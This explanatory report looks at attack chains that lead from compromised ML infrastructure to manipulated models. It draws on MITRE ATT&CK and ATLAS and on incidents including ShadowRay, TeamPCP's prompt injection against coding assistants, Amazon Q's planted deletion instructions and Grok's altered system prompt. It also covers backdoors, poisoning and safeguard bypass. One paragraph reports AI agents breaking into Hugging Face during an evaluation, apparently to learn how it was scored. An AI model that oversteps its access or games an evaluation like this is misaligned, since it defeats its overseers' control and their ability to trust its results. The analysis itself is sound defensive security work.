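# Attack chains that run from infrastructure compromise to manipulation of a machine-learning model, and how to model them

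## The two MITRE catalogues and the parts of a machine-learning system

An attack chain is the sequence of steps an intruder takes from first gaining access to a computer system to reaching a goal. A combined chain starts in ordinary computing infrastructure, for instance with a stolen password to a cloud account, and ends with an effect on a machine-learning model. The intruder may alter the data from which the model learns, replace the model file, or rewrite the instructions that the model receives before every conversation. An intruder can also copy the model without changing anything and use the copy to find inputs that will fool the original.

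MITRE, an American non-profit that runs research centres for the US government, keeps two public catalogues relevant to these attack chains. ATT&CK records what attackers do in enterprise, mobile and industrial computer systems. ATLAS, which MITRE modelled on ATT&CK, records what they do to systems that contain AI.

Any such chain runs through two layers. The infrastructure layer consists of the accounts, networks, machines, storage, code repositories and pipelines on which an organisation builds and runs a model. The ML layer consists of whatever determines the model's output: training data, weights, settings, system prompt, retrieved documents and inputs. Combined chains are possible because so many things belong to both layers. For example, a file of training examples is part of the ML layer because the model learns from it, but it is also part of the infrastructure layer because it sits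 in cloud storage, protected by the same sort of password as payroll records.

### A model's life, and who can touch each part

Suppose a company wants an assistant that answers its customers' questions. It starts with training data, in this case several years of past conversations with customers. Training code, kept in a shared repository, feeds the data to the model and adjusts the model's weights, the numbers (often billions of them) that turn an input into an output. Most companies download a base model that somebody else has trained and adapt it with their own data, so part of the assistant's behaviour comes from people outside the company. Before a full training run, data scientists experiment in a notebook, an interactive web page where they write code and run it piece by piece. Notebooks often hold working credentials for the data and the storage, which is part of what makes them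 convenient and also why intruders value them.

The full training run takes place on rented cloud machines. When it finishes, the training job saves a file of weights in the artifact store, which holds trained model files. The model registry records which saved version the team has approved for use. The company's website sends customers' questions to a network address called the serving endpoint, which runs the approved version and returns its answers.

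Two more parts shape the answers without any training. The system prompt is text that the operator places before every conversation, and it sets out the assistant's purpose, what it must refuse and what tone to take. The retrieval store is a searchable collection of documents, here product manuals and refund rules. For each question, the software selects passages that seem relevant and adds them to the model's input. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. The store is often a vector database, which searches by similarity of meaning.

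Permissions differ a good deal between companies, and small teams are apt to let everybody write everywhere. A common arrangement looks roughly like this:

| Part | Who normally reads it | Who normally writes to it | When a change reaches users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Data scientists, labelling staff, training jobs | Data engineers, automatic collection jobs, outside suppliers, sometimes the public | After the next training run that uses it |
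| Training code | Most engineers | Engineers, usually after a colleague's review | After the next training run |
| Notebook | Its owner, often the whole team | Its owner | Indirectly, through whatever its credentials open |
| Cloud compute | Platform administrators, running jobs | Platform administrators, anyone who may submit a job | After the run in progress |
| Artifact store | Data scientists, serving machines | Training jobs, release engineers | When a serving machine next loads the file |
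| Model registry | Data scientists, serving machines | Release engineers, the release pipeline | At the next deployment |
| Serving endpoint | Customers, who see answers only | Operations staff | At once |
| System prompt | Product developers, the serving software | Product developers | At the next conversation |
| Retrieval store | The serving software, staff | Anyone who may edit the source documents | Once the store has indexed the document |

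The training job usually writes to the artifact store using its own account, so anyone who can change the training code or submit a job effectively has that account's permissions. A list of named employees with write access would miss these people. Access tends to be loosest at the training data and the retrieval store, where text comes in from outside. A customer may be able to write to both just by filing a complaint.

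### Tactics, techniques and case studies

Both catalogues have the same structure. A tactic is the attacker's aim at one stage, and a technique is a way of achieving it. MITRE lays these out in a table it calls a matrix, with a column for each tactic and its techniques listed underneath.

Phishing, a simple example of an ATT&CK entry, is technique T1566 under the tactic Initial Access (Rees, *Interactive MITRE ATT&CK Matrix*). Its sub-techniques are more specific, such as messages with a malicious attachment or link. A technique can serve several aims. Valid Accounts (T1078), the use of a real login, appears in four columns of the current matrix because a stolen password may let an intruder get in, stay in, gain higher permissions and pass for an employee. Rees also warns that the columns are not a strict timeline, because attackers skip some and return to others. Defenders can use the matrix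 to name the steps of a chain, but they have to record the order of the steps somewhere else.

ATT&CK links techniques to named groups, software and campaigns. The campaigns MITRE added in October 2026 include attacks on American water utilities and an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government infrastructure.

One example from ATLAS is the technique Acquire Public AI Artifacts (AML.T0002), under the tactic Resource Development. In version 5.1.0 of MITRE's *Adversarial Threat Landscape for AI Systems*, the data file behind the ATLAS website, the technique covers searching public sources, including cloud storage and code repositories, for a model's training software, data, configurations and parameters. According to the entry, general materials help an attacker build a proxy model, a stand-in to practise on, while parts of the deployed model let the attacker craft deceptive inputs directly.

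The ATLAS counterpart of a campaign is a case study, which describes one attack as a series of techniques. The attack may be a research exercise rather than a crime. For example, a June 2025 case study is marked "exercise" in PromptRiskDB, a third-party copy of the ATLAS data. In it, researchers at the security company Cato Networks showed how attackers could plant instructions for an AI system through Jira Service Management, a help-desk product.

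Because of this mixture, it is important to know how strong the evidence for each technique is. In September 2025 MITRE began labelling each ATLAS technique by maturity, using three grades defined in its *Updates* (2025) for data version 5.0.0. *Feasible* means the technique has worked in a research or academic setting. *Demonstrated* means it has worked in a red-team exercise (a rehearsed attack by invited testers) or in a demonstration on a realistic AI-enabled system. *Realized* means a real attacker has used it against an AI-enabled system in an actual incident. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that visitors to the website can now filter the matrix by these labels. ATT&CK has no such labels and needs them less, since MITRE (2026) describes it as "grounded in real-world observations".

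The labels grade the published evidence for a technique and have little to do with its difficulty. Version 5.1.0 rates searching journals and conference proceedings as only "feasible", though any attacker can read a journal. Acquire Public AI Artifacts is "realized", while both of its visible sub-techniques, for datasets and for models, are only "demonstrated". Each label applies to a single technique, so even when every technique in a chain is "realized", the labels don't show whether any attacker has carried out the whole chain.

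### Where the catalogues overlap

The split between ATT&CK and ATLAS doesn't match the split between the infrastructure and ML layers, so an attack chain that spans both layers doesn't simply switch from one catalogue to the other halfway.

ATLAS includes a lot of material from ATT&CK. According to MITRE's *October 2021* (2021), an early set of release notes, ATLAS then had 16 tactics, 14 of which came from version 9 of ATT&CK's Enterprise matrix. Version 5.1.0 also has 16 tactics, 14 of which reference an ATT&CK tactic, but four of the 16 have creation dates between 2023 and 2025, so the two sets can't be identical. MITRE records references for techniques in the same way. Active Scanning in ATLAS references T1595 in ATT&CK, while Acquire Public AI Artifacts has no ATT&CK reference. MITRE's ATLAS data file of July 2026 still has the reference field, which lets a defender automatically look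 up which ATLAS entries have a related ATT&CK entry.

The descriptions of some inherited tactics barely mention AI. The ATLAS text for Credential Access concerns the theft of account names and passwords, with keylogging as an example, and would fit an attack on any office network. Lateral Movement, the tactic of spreading from one machine or service to others, was added to ATLAS only in October 2025. Its entry refers to the ATT&CK tactic of the same name, but MITRE wrote the description around the systems used to build models: attackers may move towards "model registries, experiment trackers, vector databases, notebooks, or training pipelines". (An experiment tracker is the log in which a team keeps the settings and results of its training runs.) An intruder who does this is using an ATLAS tactic but is still working in the infrastructure layer, with stolen logins and network connections,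 and has not yet affected any model.

Only two tactics in ATLAS have no ATT&CK reference. AI Model Access covers the ways of reaching a model, from full knowledge of its internals to indirect use through a product. AI Attack Staging covers preparation, such as training a proxy model, poisoning the target and crafting deceptive inputs. CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary article from a security-training company, says a threat model built on hosts and networks "has nothing useful to say" about these two tactics. That is mostly right for staging, since much of it happens on the attacker's own computers, but it goes too far for access. MITRE's description notes that reaching a model may require access to the system that houses it, and protecting that system is ordinary security work.

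The overlap now also runs in the other direction. MITRE's *Updates* (2026) for ATT&CK version 20, of 13 October 2026, announce "AI-focused and AI-enabled Techniques" in the Enterprise matrix. In the matrix as Rees reproduces it, two of the new techniques plainly concern attacks on a model: Direct Prompt Injection (T1699) and Indirect Prompt Injection (T1698), both under the tactic Execution. A third, Anti-Automation Evasion (T1696), is listed under Stealth with two sub-techniques, and it is unclear from the name alone whether the automation involves AI. Version 19 had already added Generate Content and Query Public AI Services. These are "AI-enabled" techniques, in which the attacker uses AI as a tool and the victim need not own a model. SCYTHE, a company that sells attack simulations, took their inclusion as a sign that attackers already use such methods, because MITRE adds techniques to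 ATT&CK based on observed operations.

ATLAS has its own, older entry for prompt injection, *LLM Prompt Injection* (AML.T0051), in which an attacker writes an input that makes a language model act in unintended ways, often by ignoring its original instructions. Its sub-technique *Indirect* covers instructions that reach the model through a separate channel, such as text from a database or website. A poisoned manual in the company's retrieval store would be an example. The new ATT&CK techniques seem, from their names, to describe the same acts, so two analysts could now correctly file the same step under different numbers in the two catalogues.

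Similar names can also refer to different attacks. ATT&CK's Poisoned Pipeline Execution (T1677) involves malicious commands in a software build pipeline, whereas poisoning in machine learning means altering training data or a model so that the resulting model misbehaves. An intruder might use the build attack to carry out machine-learning poisoning, but the build attack alone does not change a model.

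Both catalogues are growing, ATLAS faster than ATT&CK. MITRE gives the size of ATT&CK version 18 in *Updates* (2025), version 19 in *Updates* (2026), and version 20 in its release notes. The figures for ATLAS version 5.1.0 come from *MITRE ATLAS explained*, a guide by the security vendor Vectra AI, and those for the May 2026 release are round numbers from CyberDefenders.

| Catalogue and version | Date | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques |
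|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATT&CK Enterprise v18 | October 2025 | 14 | 216 | 475 |
| ATT&CK Enterprise v19 | 28 April 2026 | 15 | 222 | 475 |
| ATT&CK Enterprise v20 | 13 October 2026 | 15 | 227 | 479 |
| ATLAS data v2.2.0 | October 2021 | 16 | 30 | 17 |
| ATLAS data v5.0.0 | September 2025 | 15 | 66 | 46 |
| ATLAS data v5.1.0 | November 2025 | 16 | 84 | 56 |
| ATLAS 2026.05 | May 2026 | 16 | about 101 | about 70 |

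ATT&CK version 20 also has a Mobile matrix (12 tactics, 78 techniques and 47 sub-techniques) and one for industrial control systems (12 tactics, 78 techniques and 26 sub-techniques). Across all three matrices, it lists 182 groups, 971 pieces of software and 61 campaigns. For ATLAS, EC-Council, a body that certifies security staff, counts 57 case studies, 35 mitigations and "170 techniques", which agrees with CyberDefenders' total if the 170 includes sub-techniques. The ATLAS figures are probably higher by now, since Cunningham and Dotter report that it has moved to monthly releases. They also report that a single project, which MITRE ran with sixteen companies, added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques and more than 20 case studies.

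Much of this growth concerns AI agents, models that can operate software tools on a user's behalf. All but a few of the fifteen entries that MITRE added in September 2025 involve an agent's memory, configuration or tools. The totals therefore partly reflect what contributors have chosen to study, and they are a poor measure of how many attacks take place. They also go out of date quickly. ATT&CK version 19 has the extra tactic because MITRE split Defense Evasion into Stealth and Defense Impairment. ATLAS version 5.1.0 predates the split and still has a tactic called Defense Evasion, so a label can be ambiguous without a version number.

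### The crossing step

The catalogues do not mark where a chain passes from infrastructure to the model, so defenders need a separate term for that point. The crossing step is where an attacker with infrastructure access becomes able to use write access to change the model's behaviour, or read access to study the model in order to fool it.

A little notation makes it easier to see which accesses count. Let training be a procedure $T$ that turns a base model $\theta_0$, data $D$ and code $C$ into weights $\theta$. Let the finished model produce an answer $y$ to a customer's question $x$:

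$$\theta = T(\theta_0, D, C), \qquad y = f_\theta(s, r(x), x)$$

Here $s$ is the system prompt and $r(x)$ stands for the passages the retrieval store returns for that question. Every customer controls $x$. An intruder crosses by writing when they gain the power to change anything else on the right-hand sides: the data, the code, the base model, the finished weights, the system prompt or the stored documents. Changes to $D$ or to the weights are poisoning in the usual sense. A change to $s$ or to the documents can still reverse the assistant's answers without changing the weights.

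Some poisoning produces a backdoor, hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as an odd phrase. With tampered weights $\theta'$, the model $f_{\theta'}$ gives nearly the same answers as $f_\theta$ to ordinary questions, so a team that tests it only on those will see nothing wrong. When a question contains the trigger, the model gives the attacker's answer.

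A crossing requires write access to a part that feeds a model somebody uses. An intruder who overwrites last year's weights in the artifact store has not made a crossing if the registry points to this year's version and no serving machine loads the old file. So for each part in the first table, the defender needs to know who can write to it and what reads from it next. Companies often keep a list of who can write to each part but have to reconstruct what reads from it.

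Crossing by reading changes nothing in the victim's system. The attacker wants to find a small alteration $\delta$ to an input $x$ such that the model gives a wrong answer to $x + \delta$. With access only to the serving endpoint, the attacker must send many trial inputs and infer the model's weak spots from the answers, and the operator can limit or log those trials. A copy of the weights $\theta$ lets the attacker calculate in which direction a change to each part of the input moves the output, as often as necessary and on a private machine. (Text comes in whole words, so the attacker searches over substitutions instead, but a copy of the weights helps in the same way.) For this reason, CyberDefenders call the level of access "the central variable in ML attacks", and MITRE notes in its text on AI Attack Staging that attackers can do some of this work offline, where a defender can hardly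 interfere. The victim's own logs may show nothing after the file is copied.

Stealing less than the weights can also count as crossing from infrastructure compromise to model manipulation. Training data lets an attacker build a proxy model that errs in similar ways, and the system prompt shows which refusals the attacker has to get around. A thief who copies weights only to sell them has not manipulated a model. But at the time of the theft, this looks the same as stealing weights for an attack, so a cautious defender will treat both as a crossing.

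Several kinds of attack affect machine-learning systems without any crossing. Some model file formats, the best known being Python's pickle format, can carry instructions that a computer executes when it loads the file. An attacker who plants such a file wants to run code on the victim's machine, and the model inside may answer as it did before. In ATLAS, the tactic Execution covers malicious code "embedded in AI artifacts or software". The attack affects the infrastructure layer, even though a model file delivered the code. It can also be an early step of a combined chain. If the planted code then alters the weights of another model, that alteration is the crossing.

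Intruders also steal computing power. The machines that train models are expensive, and intruders often want only to use them, for instance to mine cryptocurrency, as some did in the ShadowRay campaign against exposed computing clusters. In SesameOp, an ATLAS case study to which the security company Zenity contributed, attackers used OpenAI's Assistants API, a commercial AI service, as a hidden channel for sending orders to their malicious software. According to Zenity, they hid their traffic among legitimate use of the service, and nobody tampered with a model. SesameOp still counts towards the ATLAS total, so the number of case studies is a poor measure of how many models attackers have manipulated.

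## Incident records: what intruders did once inside machine-learning infrastructure

Public accounts of break-ins at companies that run machine learning usually establish how the intruders got in and what they took, but are much vaguer about what happened to the models. Investigators often find that a stolen account could have overwritten a model, but have no evidence of whether anyone used it to do so. Gaining that power is enough to meet the definition of the crossing step. It therefore helps to ask, for each incident, both whether the intruders gained the power to change or study a model and whether they used it.

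### ShadowRay, 2023–24

Ray is an open-source framework, maintained by Anyscale, that distributes Python programs across many machines. Companies use it to train, tune and serve models too large for one computer. In March 2024 the security company Oligo reported that attackers had been breaking into Ray clusters for at least seven months.

The intruders got in through Ray's job-submission interface, which required no authentication. According to Oligo Security's *ShadowRay Attack AI Workloads Actively Exploited in the Wild*, anyone who could reach a cluster's dashboard could run programs on the cluster, and popular deployment templates left the dashboard open to the internet. Outside researchers had reported five flaws in Ray to Anyscale in late 2023. Anyscale fixed four and disputed the fifth, CVE-2023-48022, arguing that Ray is designed to run submitted code and that users must keep it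 inside a protected network. Many automated scanners skip disputed flaws, so teams with exposed clusters often had no warning.

Many of the clusters ran with full administrator rights. Oligo found passwords for production databases on them, along with private keys for logging in to other machines, cloud credentials, and tokens for OpenAI, Stripe, Slack and Hugging Face, the largest public hub for AI models. The attackers had installed cryptocurrency miners, copied the machines' password hashes, and opened reverse shells, which let an intruder keep running commands on a machine. One of their mining accounts ranked 148th of 3,216 in its pool.

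Much of the evidence came from the victims' dashboards, where Ray keeps a history of submitted jobs. The oldest reverse shell dated from 5 September 2023, before the researchers disclosed the flaw. Oligo counted hundreds of compromised clusters, each made up of many machines, and estimated that the machines that might have been compromised were worth almost a billion dollars. The victims' losses were presumably far smaller.

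The attackers could almost certainly have changed a model on some of these clusters. The clusters were doing production AI work at the time, and a Hugging Face token of the kind Oligo found lets its holder overwrite existing models. Oligo writes that an attacker "could affect an AI model's integrity or accuracy", steal models, or infect them during training, but describes no case of any of this happening.

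MITRE has recorded the campaign both as C0045 in ATT&CK (*ShadowRay*, 2024) and as case study AML.CS0023 in *ATLAS* (2020, cited here in its July 2026 version).

| | ATT&CK campaign C0045 | ATLAS case AML.CS0023 |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Ten Enterprise techniques in alphabetical order | Seven steps, each linked to the next |
| Dates | September 2023 to March 2024 | 5 September 2023 |
| Entry | Exploitation of exposed Ray servers | Scanning for exposed dashboards, then submission of jobs |
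| Activity on the machines | Running Python, changing shell settings, gaining administrator rights, disguising code, downloading tools, looking up network addresses | Reverse shells |
| Credentials | Password hashes | Login keys, cloud credentials, cluster secrets, and tokens for OpenAI, Hugging Face and Stripe |
| Computing power | Cryptocurrency mining on graphics processors | Mining, as an example of financial harm |
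| Models and training data | Nothing | Collection and replacement of models, both as things attackers "could" do |

An analyst who read only the ATT&CK entry would think ShadowRay was a cryptomining campaign whose victims happened to run AI software. The entry lists the theft of password hashes but not the theft of cloud credentials or Hugging Face tokens, which mattered more for the models. Nothing in it would prompt a victim to check whether the weights in its artifact store had been altered or replaced.

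The ATLAS case has the opposite weakness. It omits the steps by which the attackers gained administrator rights and hid their code, and it mixes observation with conjecture. Oligo saw the miners, the reverse shells and the exposed credentials. MITRE describes the sixth step, in which attackers use Hugging Face tokens to replace the victim's models, only as a possibility. But it classes the whole case as an "Incident" and tags that step with the technique number for a compromised model supply chain. A program that reads only the labels and numbers will therefore count ShadowRay as a real attack in which the attackers replaced a model.

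The links between the steps cause a similar problem. In the data file, model replacement leads to the last step, financial harm, where MITRE puts the mining. But mining requires only control of the machines, so anyone who treated the seven steps as a strict sequence would wrongly conclude that protecting the models could stop it.

Both entries on ShadowRay also rely on essentially one investigation, by Oligo, so they do not independently confirm each other. The ATT&CK entry cites Oligo for every technique. The ATLAS case credits Oligo as the reporter of the incident, though it lists other references, including Anyscale's statement and a post by the security company Protect AI.

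### ShadowRay 2.0

Anyscale did not remove the disputed behaviour, and more people exposed Ray to the internet. *ShadowRay 2.0* (Lumelsky and Elbaz, 2025) describes a second campaign, which Oligo's researchers discovered in early November 2025. The paper reports more than 230,000 Ray servers reachable from the internet, up from a few thousand at the time of the first campaign. Some of these are honeypots, decoys set up to attract attackers, and the researchers confirmed only a portion as vulnerable or already compromised.

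The attackers were new but used the same unprotected job interface. They used Ray's own scheduler to run their program on every machine in a cluster, in at least one case more than a thousand. They then used the compromised clusters to search for other exposed ones. Lumelsky and Elbaz think the operation may have started in September 2024.

The attackers again used the machines mainly to mine cryptocurrency. They limited themselves to about 60% of a cluster's processors, gave their programs the names of ordinary system services and hid their use of graphics processors from Ray's monitoring. They shut down rival miners and blocked their mining pools. They also flooded other websites with traffic from the captured machines and stole credentials that gave full control of a production database.

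On compromised machines, the attackers could see users' requests, application code and proprietary models. One server was attached to a shared network drive holding 240 gigabytes of source code, models and datasets. Lumelsky and Elbaz say that attackers "could steal" such models, but do not report that any were altered.

The investigators could follow the campaign closely because the attackers kept their malware in a public GitLab repository, where anyone could see their revisions. GitLab removed the account on 5 November. A replacement went live on GitHub five days later, and GitHub blocked it on 17 November. The attackers opened another within two hours.

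The 60% limit also suggests why the attackers might have left the models alone. They earned money as long as the owners noticed nothing, and a model that started giving strange answers could have led engineers to inspect the machines. But this incentive to stay unnoticed doesn't protect a victim whose cluster several groups have entered. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw multiple groups competing for the same processors, and some killed the owners' jobs to make room for their own.

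Other thieves steal only the use of a model. In the ATLAS case LLM Jacking, attackers entered through a known vulnerability in a web framework and found cloud credentials on the victims' systems. They tested which language models the credentials could call and checked whether the account logged prompts. They then set up a relay so they could sell access to other criminals. Sysdig, the security company that reported the scheme in May 2024, estimated the worst-case cost of the stolen use of one model at $46,000 a day. The models would have responded to the thieves' customers as they do to legitimate users.

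### The supply-chain compromises of March 2026

Both ShadowRay campaigns began with the victims' own exposed machines. In March 2026, TeamPCP, a group that Google's threat analysts track as UNC6780, instead reached its victims through software they trusted.

According to OpenSourceMalware's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Campaign* (2026), the attack started with a single credential the group had stolen from the build pipeline of Trivy, an open-source tool that checks software for security flaws. NopalCyber's *TeamPCP Supply Chain Compromise* (2026) reports that the credential still worked because an earlier attempt to replace Trivy's compromised credentials had been incomplete. On 19 March the group used the leftover access to publish a malicious release of Trivy. It also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's add-on for automated build systems, and all seven on a related add-on, to malicious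 code. A build pipeline that fetched either add-on by one of these labels would then run the attackers' code with the pipeline's own permissions.

The attack spread from Trivy to LiteLLM, an AI gateway, a program that sits between a company's applications and the models they call. TeamPCP published malicious versions of LiteLLM. Hive Pro's *TeamPCP's Automated Supply Chain* names five software platforms that the campaign reached in all, including two widely used package libraries. NopalCyber says the campaign exposed credentials across cloud services, build systems and AI infrastructure.

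Outside researchers noticed the malicious Trivy release the day it came out. OpenSourceMalware's head researcher sent a colleague a one-line note about Trivy that day, 19 March. Noticing a malicious release is much easier than working out what the attackers did with each stolen credential before anyone revoked it.

Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, worked on several of the break-ins. According to Help Net Security's *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill*, Mandiant found that the group stole proprietary AI data and credentials for AI services, and used prompt injection against AI coding assistants and against security scanners built on language models.

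Of the criminal cases so far, this one comes closest to a combined chain because the group used prompt injection. An intruder who can write to a code repository can leave text there that a coding assistant or a scanner will later read. If the model follows instructions in that text, the intruder has used write access to ordinary files to control the model's output. But Help Net Security does not report which assistants the group attacked, whether the injections worked, or whether the group planted them through repositories it had already broken into.

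The stolen AI data is similarly hard to classify. If it included weights or training data, the thieves could study a model and so crossed from the infrastructure to the model by reading, but they did not cross if it consisted of customer lists from an AI company. Malicious code inside the gateway could also, in principle, read or rewrite every prompt and answer that passes through, but the harm NopalCyber describes is the loss of credentials.

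The group's known habits suggest that it had little interest in changing models. NopalCyber calls it financially motivated. According to Hive Pro, the group used compromised cloud systems to relay traffic, scan for new targets, mine cryptocurrency, and carry out ransomware and extortion. It could profit from all of these without knowing what the victim's models do.

### Changes that reached a model through its instructions

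On 13 July 2025 a person using the name "lkmanka58" added code containing hostile instructions to the repository of Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding assistant that programmers install as an extension to their editor. The person used a GitHub access token with wider permissions than it should have had. The code started an Amazon Q agent on the programmer's machine with instructions to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon included the code in version 1.84.0, released on 17 July.

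Amazon identified and acknowledged the problem on 23 July, ten days after the change and six after the release, and had withdrawn the version by 25 July. According to Amazon's security bulletin, quoted in MITRE's ATLAS case study of the incident, the code reached users but "was unsuccessful in executing due to a syntax error". Amazon said the code affected no services or customer environments.

The intruder wrote to a code repository and so gained control of the text that a model would receive as its instructions, on machines where the model could act on them. This is a crossing from infrastructure compromise to model manipulation, even though the intruder did not touch the model's weights. Whatever review the extension normally went through did not stop the change, and the faulty version remained available for about a week. After the release, only the intruder's own mistake prevented harm.

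The case also shows that such an attack takes little skill. The Amazon Q intruder needed only a token and a paragraph of English, whereas changing a model's weights to make it misbehave in a particular way requires some knowledge of machine learning.

Two months earlier, in May 2025, Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, brought up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions from users of the social network X. xAI attributed this to an unauthorised change to Grok's system prompt, which directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company said the change had bypassed its review process, and promised to publish Grok's system prompts and add checks and round-the-clock monitoring.

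xAI did not name the person responsible. Getting round an internal review suggests somebody who already had legitimate access, so the Grok case may not involve a break-in at all. It does establish the later part of the chain. One edit to a system prompt changed the model's answers to a very large number of people. People noticed because the new answers were absurdly out of place. If the edit had affected only questions about South African politics, readers might well have taken the replies for Grok's ordinary opinions.

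Some misuse of stolen access is harder to classify. Microsoft reported that a group it calls Storm-2139 collected customers' exposed credentials from public sources and used them to access generative AI services. The group then bypassed the safeguards and let its users produce illicit images, including intimate images of celebrities. Paying customers can also try to bypass a model's refusals, so that step doesn't require stolen credentials. But MITRE adds in its summary that the group "modified service capabilities". If that means it changed the settings on its victims' accounts, the group used write access to move from infrastructure compromise to model manipulation.

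In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while taking part in a cyber-security evaluation. METR, which evaluates AI models, reported in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the evaluation was scored. That would give them a reason to read files, but it doesn't show whether they also altered any of the models or datasets that Hugging Face hosts.

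### What the counts contain

Of the 54 ATLAS case studies numbered 5 to 58, MITRE labels 38 as exercises and 16 as incidents. The sixteen incidents can be grouped by outcome:

| Outcome | Cases | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of data, computing power, model access or a model's capabilities | PyTorch dependency, ShadowRay, LLM Jacking, SesameOp, LAMEHUG, Postmark, copying of Claude | 7 |
| Inputs meant to fool or steer a model | Tay, ID.me, phishing-page detector, ProKYC, Skynet, Storm-2139 | 6 |
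| Malicious code inside model files | Models on Hugging Face | 1 |
| Exposed data and credentials, found by researchers | Clearview AI | 1 |
| Hostile instructions planted through a code repository | Amazon Q | 1 |

Theft is thus the largest group, though only ShadowRay involved cryptocurrency mining. The PyTorch and Postmark attacks both used AI software to carry out ordinary data theft. In the PyTorch case, which lasted from 25 to 30 December 2022, attackers uploaded a malicious package with the same name as a component of PyTorch, a widely used machine-learning library. The package collected sensitive information from the machines that installed it. In the Postmark case, someone published a connector that let AI agents send email, waited until it had passed a thousand downloads a week, then released a version that sent the publisher a copy of every message.

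The second group contains real manipulation of models, but mostly without a break-in. In two of these incidents, the attackers used the same channels as ordinary users. One man wore wigs to match stolen identities, got past the automated face checks of the verification company ID.me and collected at least $3.4 million in unemployment benefits. In 2016, Twitter users sent abusive messages to Microsoft's chatbot Tay until it produced abuse of its own.

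MITRE classifies the case of Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to police forces, as an incident, although the only known intruders were researchers. A misconfigured code repository let anyone register an account. The repository contained production credentials and keys to storage that held 70,000 video samples. MITRE comments that someone with access to training data could make the model misidentify people at will. The case does not establish that an intruder could have written to the video samples, or that a model would later have trained on them.

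None of the sixteen incidents is a clear case of an intruder breaking in, altering a victim's model or its instructions, and having the change take effect. The Amazon Q attack failed at the last stage, and whether Storm-2139 qualifies depends on what "modified" means.

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, a much larger collection, gives a similar impression. It gathers press reports of harm involving AI, from discrimination to malfunctions. @IT (2026), a Japanese site for IT professionals, reviewed the roughly 9,900 entries from August 2024 to August 2026 and found about 240 (roughly 2%) in which an AI system was the target of an attack. Only some of those attacks led to confirmed harm. The number of attacks rose over the period, and most of the confirmed harm occurred in the second half, which @IT connects with the spread of AI agents.

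The attacks it found generally involved the AI's inputs and permissions rather than the inside of a model. They used familiar methods, such as abuse of permissions, contaminated supply chains and ransom demands.

The monitor has no category for attacks on AI, so the 2% figure rests on the author's own classification of entries that partly automatic processing had already sorted. It is a share of all kinds of problems with AI, which makes it a poor guide to how often a given system is attacked. It counts every kind of attack, whether or not a break-in was involved, and leaves out attacks that no journalist wrote about, because the monitor draws on press reports.

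### Why so few altered models appear

Quiet changes to a model are especially likely to be missing from incident records. @IT points out that a manipulated AI system can keep running as specified, without errors or interruptions, while giving wrong answers. The manipulation leaves no record unless the person who receives an answer notices, and a backdoor is even harder to notice.

Cryptocurrency mining is conspicuous because it uses electricity and expensive processors and maintains a connection to a mining pool. Some pools also publish rankings of their members. Stolen model access eventually appears on someone's bill, but unexpected charges can have other causes. Help Net Security reports that an accounting agent stuck in a loop ran up about $50,000 in cloud charges in less than an hour, with no attacker involved.

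Oligo's researchers discovered the ShadowRay intrusions by reading job histories on exposed dashboards. An outside researcher noticed the malicious Trivy release, and users noticed Grok's replies. Neither ShadowRay report describes anyone comparing a victim's weights with a clean copy, the check that would have revealed a changed model.

One possible explanation for the scarcity is therefore that attackers prefer easier profit. To make money from an altered model, an intruder needs to know what the model decides, who relies on it and how a particular wrong answer would pay. A cryptocurrency miner or a stolen token brings in money at once from any victim. ShadowRay supports this explanation better than any other incident, because the attackers had extensive access to many models, and the researchers, who could see much of what they did with it, found them mining cryptocurrency and collecting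 credentials.

Ray's history shows the jobs that the attackers submitted, including those that opened reverse shells, but it may not show what the attackers then did through those shells. Lumelsky and Elbaz saw one reverse shell that stayed open for 22 hours.

The other reading is that nobody looks, and one of ATLAS's incidents shows what a search can find. Researchers at the antivirus company Norton went through the logs of a commercial system that detects phishing pages from their appearance. They found that criminals had fooled the system's brand-recognition component by blurring, cropping, stretching or restyling companies' logos. Other parts of the system caught the pages, so customers would have had no reason to complain, and the attacks could easily have gone unrecorded if the researchers hadn't searched the logs. Those logs contained the manipulated inputs, but a log of inputs would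 not show that somebody had replaced the model's weights.

The counts alone cannot decide between the two readings. Let $p$ be the fraction of intrusions in which the attacker alters a model, $d_t$ the chance that such tampering becomes publicly known, and $d_o$ the same chance for all other intrusions. The expected share $q$ of tampering among the publicly known cases is

$$q = \frac{p\,d_t}{p\,d_t + (1-p)\,d_o}$$

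If attackers alter a model in one intrusion out of a thousand, and tampering is as likely to come to light as anything else, then $q$ is 0.1%. If they alter a model in one intrusion out of ten, but tampering is a hundred times less likely to come to light, then $q$ is about 0.11%. Under either assumption, the expected number of tampering cases in a collection of 240 known intrusions is about a quarter, so most such collections would contain none. The figures are invented, but they show that tampering could be a hundred times more common without any visible difference in the records.

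The two readings probably apply to different attackers. Those who scan the internet for any exposed cluster usually don't know what a victim's model is for, so a preference for easy profit is a convincing explanation for them. It is a much weaker explanation for an intruder who picked a company because of what its model decides, such as which payments look fraudulent. That intruder could benefit from changing the model's output and would have good reason to keep the change small. The published incidents mainly involve the first kind of attacker, so they are poor evidence about the second. To learn more, investigators would have to check the models after intrusions that looked like only mining or credential theft, and publish the results even when they found nothing wrong.

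## Red-team exercises: how testers got from a stolen password to a model

Testers invited to break into a company's systems record each step as they take it, so they know which permission gave them access to the model and what they did once they had it. Investigators of real break-ins can rarely establish these facts.

### IBM's seven scenarios

The most detailed public account comes from X-Force Red, an IBM team that attacks its clients' systems at their request. *Becoming the trainer* describes seven scenarios that Hawkins and his colleagues carried out for clients. Hawkins names no clients and describes each scenario as something "an attacker" does, so it is hard to separate what happened at a client from what he recreated for the article.

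The scenarios involve MLflow, open-source software that records training runs and keeps a model registry; SageMaker, Amazon's cloud service for building and running models; and Azure ML, Microsoft's equivalent. Every scenario requires a working login or key. Hawkins says attackers commonly find these on shared drives, internal wikis, employees' computers and public code repositories, or trick people into handing them over.

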